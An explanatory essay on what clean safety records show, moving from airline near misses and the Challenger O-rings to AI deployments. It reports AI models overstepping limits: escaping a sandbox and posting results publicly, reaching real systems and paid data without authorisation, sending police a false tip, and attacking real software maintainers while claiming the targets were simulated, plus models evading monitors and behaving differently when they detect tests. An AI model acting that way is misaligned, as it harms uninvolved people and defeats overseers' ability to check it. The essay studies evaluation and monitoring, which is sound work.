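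Behaviour in real storms does not always match these experiments. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated. Their needless evacuation played only a minor part in how they responded to the next warning, for Hurricane Fran.

### Airlines and other expert institutions

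Airlines have far more experience of near misses than any participant in an experiment. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents without clear signs of serious danger. In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Peter Madsen says that learning requires a near miss to belong to a recognised category. People must also know that this category has caused accidents before, which excludes dangers that have not yet caused one.

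The researchers give the example of Southwest Flight 1455, which crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000 and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had used a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach. The approach had worked before, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737. Each safe landing made a risky practice seem more normal.

Near misses can also reveal differences between places that have had no accidents. At four American airports with advanced ground surveillance, no two aircraft collided on the taxiways during one month, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 such events in 253,360 encounters between aircraft, Minneapolis 6 in 64,607, New York's Kennedy airport 8 in 148,883 and Memphis 5 in 16,433. Memphis had the fewest, but its rate of about 30 per 100,000 encounters was more than three times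 that of any of the other three. The researchers warn that such figures are open to interpretation, since staff at a busy airport may be good at keeping aircraft close together safely. Turning the rates into a risk of collision would require knowing how often a close encounter becomes a collision, and a month without collisions provides little evidence on that.

Laboratory studies cannot show how strongly outcome bias affects institutions such as airlines and hospitals. In a typical study, a participant working alone reads a short account of a decision, usually with the odds supplied, and rates it. An airline or hospital has to estimate the odds itself, but it can also compare many similar cases, interview the people involved and ask several specialists to review the decision. Those procedures might correct an individual's bias, though pressure to reward good results might make it worse.

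Expertise alone does not seem to remove the bias. The news report *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study with simulated flight scenarios in which pilots' ratings of decisions depended significantly on how the flights had turned out. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. They also cite a study suggesting that the bias weakens with seniority.

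An organisation's priorities may also affect whether staff recognise near misses. Design World describes a study, co-authored by Madsen, of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the project's importance was clear.

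## What uneventful AI deployments can show

AI models answer billions of queries a day, mostly without visible harm. No investor or airline has a record that large. Some developers consider this record one of their best sources of knowledge about safety. Critics think these developers are complacent, like Taleb's Russian roulette players, who forget that there is a bullet in the gun.

### Learning from deployment

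OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made its case for releasing AI systems in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from March 2025. It once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems more cautiously than seemed necessary, so OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It therefore argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and calls this policy iterative deployment.

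The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect continuity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, experience with today's systems should be a fairly good guide to later ones.

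Much of the value of iterative deployment lies in exposing failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case. Staff had begun limited use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. Once it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results on a public website. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

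OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This short record is some evidence that the safeguards work, because the same model had misbehaved often enough for staff to notice during a limited trial. If the safeguards were useless, it would probably have misbehaved again by then. The record is much weaker evidence that they prevent a failure that happens once in ten thousand tasks.

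Very large records can rule out some risks. If a billion independent uses produced no failure of a certain kind, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about three per billion. At a rate of one in a million, we would expect about a thousand failures. But at billions of queries a day, three per billion still allows several failures daily. A company could accept that rate for rude answers, but not for usable instructions for a weapon.

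Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 post for a different reason. He thought it inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such evidence seldom exists before a rare catastrophe, so who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the record of past deployments.

### Challenger and the flights before it

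In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that NASA officials had repeatedly approved launches despite a known problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he complained that people at NASA had accepted earlier flights without failure as an argument for taking the same risk again. Fifteen years before Taleb's book, he compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

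The flight record could hardly have settled that disagreement. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned, which had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were right. The likelihood ratio was therefore only about 1.3 in the managers' favour. The loss of the 25th flight was a thousand times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'.

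The condition of the seals on those 24 flights was better evidence of the risk than the safe landings were. Some flights had come back with eroded seals, and officials reasoned that a seal eroded through a third of its radius still had a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Such near misses should raise an observer's estimate of the danger. The final launch also took place in colder weather than any before it. Because cold makes rubber seals less flexible, even 24 flights with perfect seals would have been weak evidence that the seals would hold that morning.

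The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation that gets away with breaking its own safety rules gradually comes to treat the breaches as normal. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea to AI. He observes that companies let AI systems take consequential actions based on untrustworthy output, and relax or drop human oversight because this usually goes well. He writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

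Both men worry especially about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Willison wonders whether anyone will care before it causes serious economic harm that makes the news. A clean record is particularly weak evidence of safety from prompt injection because attackers choose when to strike. If no capable attacker has yet tried, the system has not been tested against this threat, however many customers it has served. But Rehberger's argument is about how organisations come to take risks, and the comparison with NASA does not show how large those risks are.

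### Do AI records meet the conditions?

AI deployments fall short on all three conditions for an informative clean record: an unchanging process, independent trials and observers who notice every failure.

Developers keep replacing the process that produces the outcomes. In its post, OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions contributing to a catastrophe. That claim does not extend to their successors. Giving the same model wider permissions also changes the gamble. A model that can only write text may have the same flaws as one that can send email and run programs, but it has fewer ways to do damage.

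The length of a task matters as well. Before using its model Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in the monitored use that followed. Anthropic also found long-running tasks hard to test in 24 hours.

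Uneventful runs of a model are probably not independent evidence of safety, because every copy has the same internal parameters. A situation that makes one copy misbehave will tend to do the same to others. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which had 43 of the runs. A model that misbehaves in about a fifth of its attempts at one task can complete millions of other tasks without incident, and those tasks would not test its behaviour on the one that matters.

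Severe failures may also require a combination of circumstances that rarely occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic has reported four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If so, the incidents are weak evidence of danger to ordinary customers, and millions of ordinary conversations are also weak evidence of how Claude will behave when someone gives it such a task in a supposed simulation that is connected to real systems.

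### Failures that nobody noticed

Anthropic's search for these incidents shows how a record can look cleaner than it is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic discovered only in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

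Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This gives some reassurance that Anthropic's files don't contain more such cases, but it also shows how much a failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The models had not become safer between the two searches; most of the added transcripts showed no sign of the internet access that had made the incidents possible.

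Another failure also went unnoticed outside the company. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anyone who assessed the model's conduct in August would have counted 18 July as uneventful.

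Two days after the notification, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended action. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal. All of them arose in evaluations and internal use, so they do not provide a failure rate for customers. They do show that failures can go unreported even when the developer is also the user.

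Automatic monitors may miss failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often justified an attack by claiming, on invalid grounds, that its target was simulated. They note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because this kind of reasoning made the actions look acceptable. A monitor that relies on the model's account of its actions can miss a failure because of the same faulty reasoning that caused it.

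### Sampling the alternative histories

An AI developer can restore a model to an earlier point and run it again. Because models choose their outputs partly at random, the runs can differ, so the developer can observe some of what Taleb calls alternative histories. Investors cannot do this, since they cannot return to 2012 and buy the same asset a thousand times.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate the chance that it will answer a question in a particular harmful way without waiting for it to do so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's "elicitation probability". A query that has produced ten harmless answers may still have a one-in-a-thousand elicitation probability for a harmful one, which a pass-or-fail record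 would not show.

Jones and colleagues used these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than their tests. They generated up to 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances, took a small sample and measured each query's elicitation probability, p. They then converted p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest queries, the score tends to increase in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

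log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

where a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from the ten highest scores in the sample. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a larger deployment. A test of 1,000 queries, for example, shows how the risk grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the line extends this to the top 0.001%, which a deployment of 100,000 queries would reach.

When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the worst query came that close. This standard is coarse, since a forecast of 1% would meet it if the true risk were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But the forecasts still reveal far more about the risk than a record of 900 harmless answers could. Their method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time,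 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Marks's claim that risk cannot be measured even afterwards therefore does not hold for a fixed query and a fixed answer. Developers can inspect the model's probabilities, like the chambers of the revolver. But they don't know in advance which queries people will send. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt and users find new applications. The researchers tested their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand queries to a billion would take six. Their experiments also used single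 answers and multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than the long tasks in the 2026 incidents.

### Replaying an incident

During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary, so researchers can restart it partway through. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI took a summary from just before Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer and the internet connection were real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the responses.

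After about four edits, most of Mythos 5's answers to direct questions described the attack as harmful and outside the task. After 16 edits, it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 31%.

Marks could not tell from one battle whether Bob the Unlucky had planned badly or had bad luck, but these replays make a similar question easier to answer. An unlucky guess in an ambiguous situation could explain what Mythos 5 did in the original transcript, but that explanation is much less plausible if the model carries on after the ambiguity is removed. Anthropic got a similar result with one of its own incidents after altering the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation.

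Järviniemi and colleagues next tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When a model stopped before that point, they read its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
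| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might not stop, and OpenAI's two later models in the table did attempt deliveries. The reasons for stopping are less certain than the rates because they come from the models' own reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour.

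A replay also has to simulate what websites and people would have done, and in the real incident the amount of harm depended partly on how the maintainer responded. The 60% for Mythos 5 is therefore an estimate of how often it attempts an attack in such scenarios, not of how often someone gets hurt. OpenAI, which replayed a small set of its own incidents to test its new safeguards, likewise cautions that a replay may not follow the original course, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. The randomness is useful for sampling alternative histories, but the imperfect reconstruction means that some of the samples start from conditions that differ from those of the original incident.

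Unlike a revolver, a model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real targets. Recognising a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. AISI could not rule out the same problem in separate tests of whether models would undermine safety research.

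More clean results of the same kind would not resolve this, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would pass any number of such tests. Salako and Zhao's assessor becomes less confident as that sort of record gets longer.
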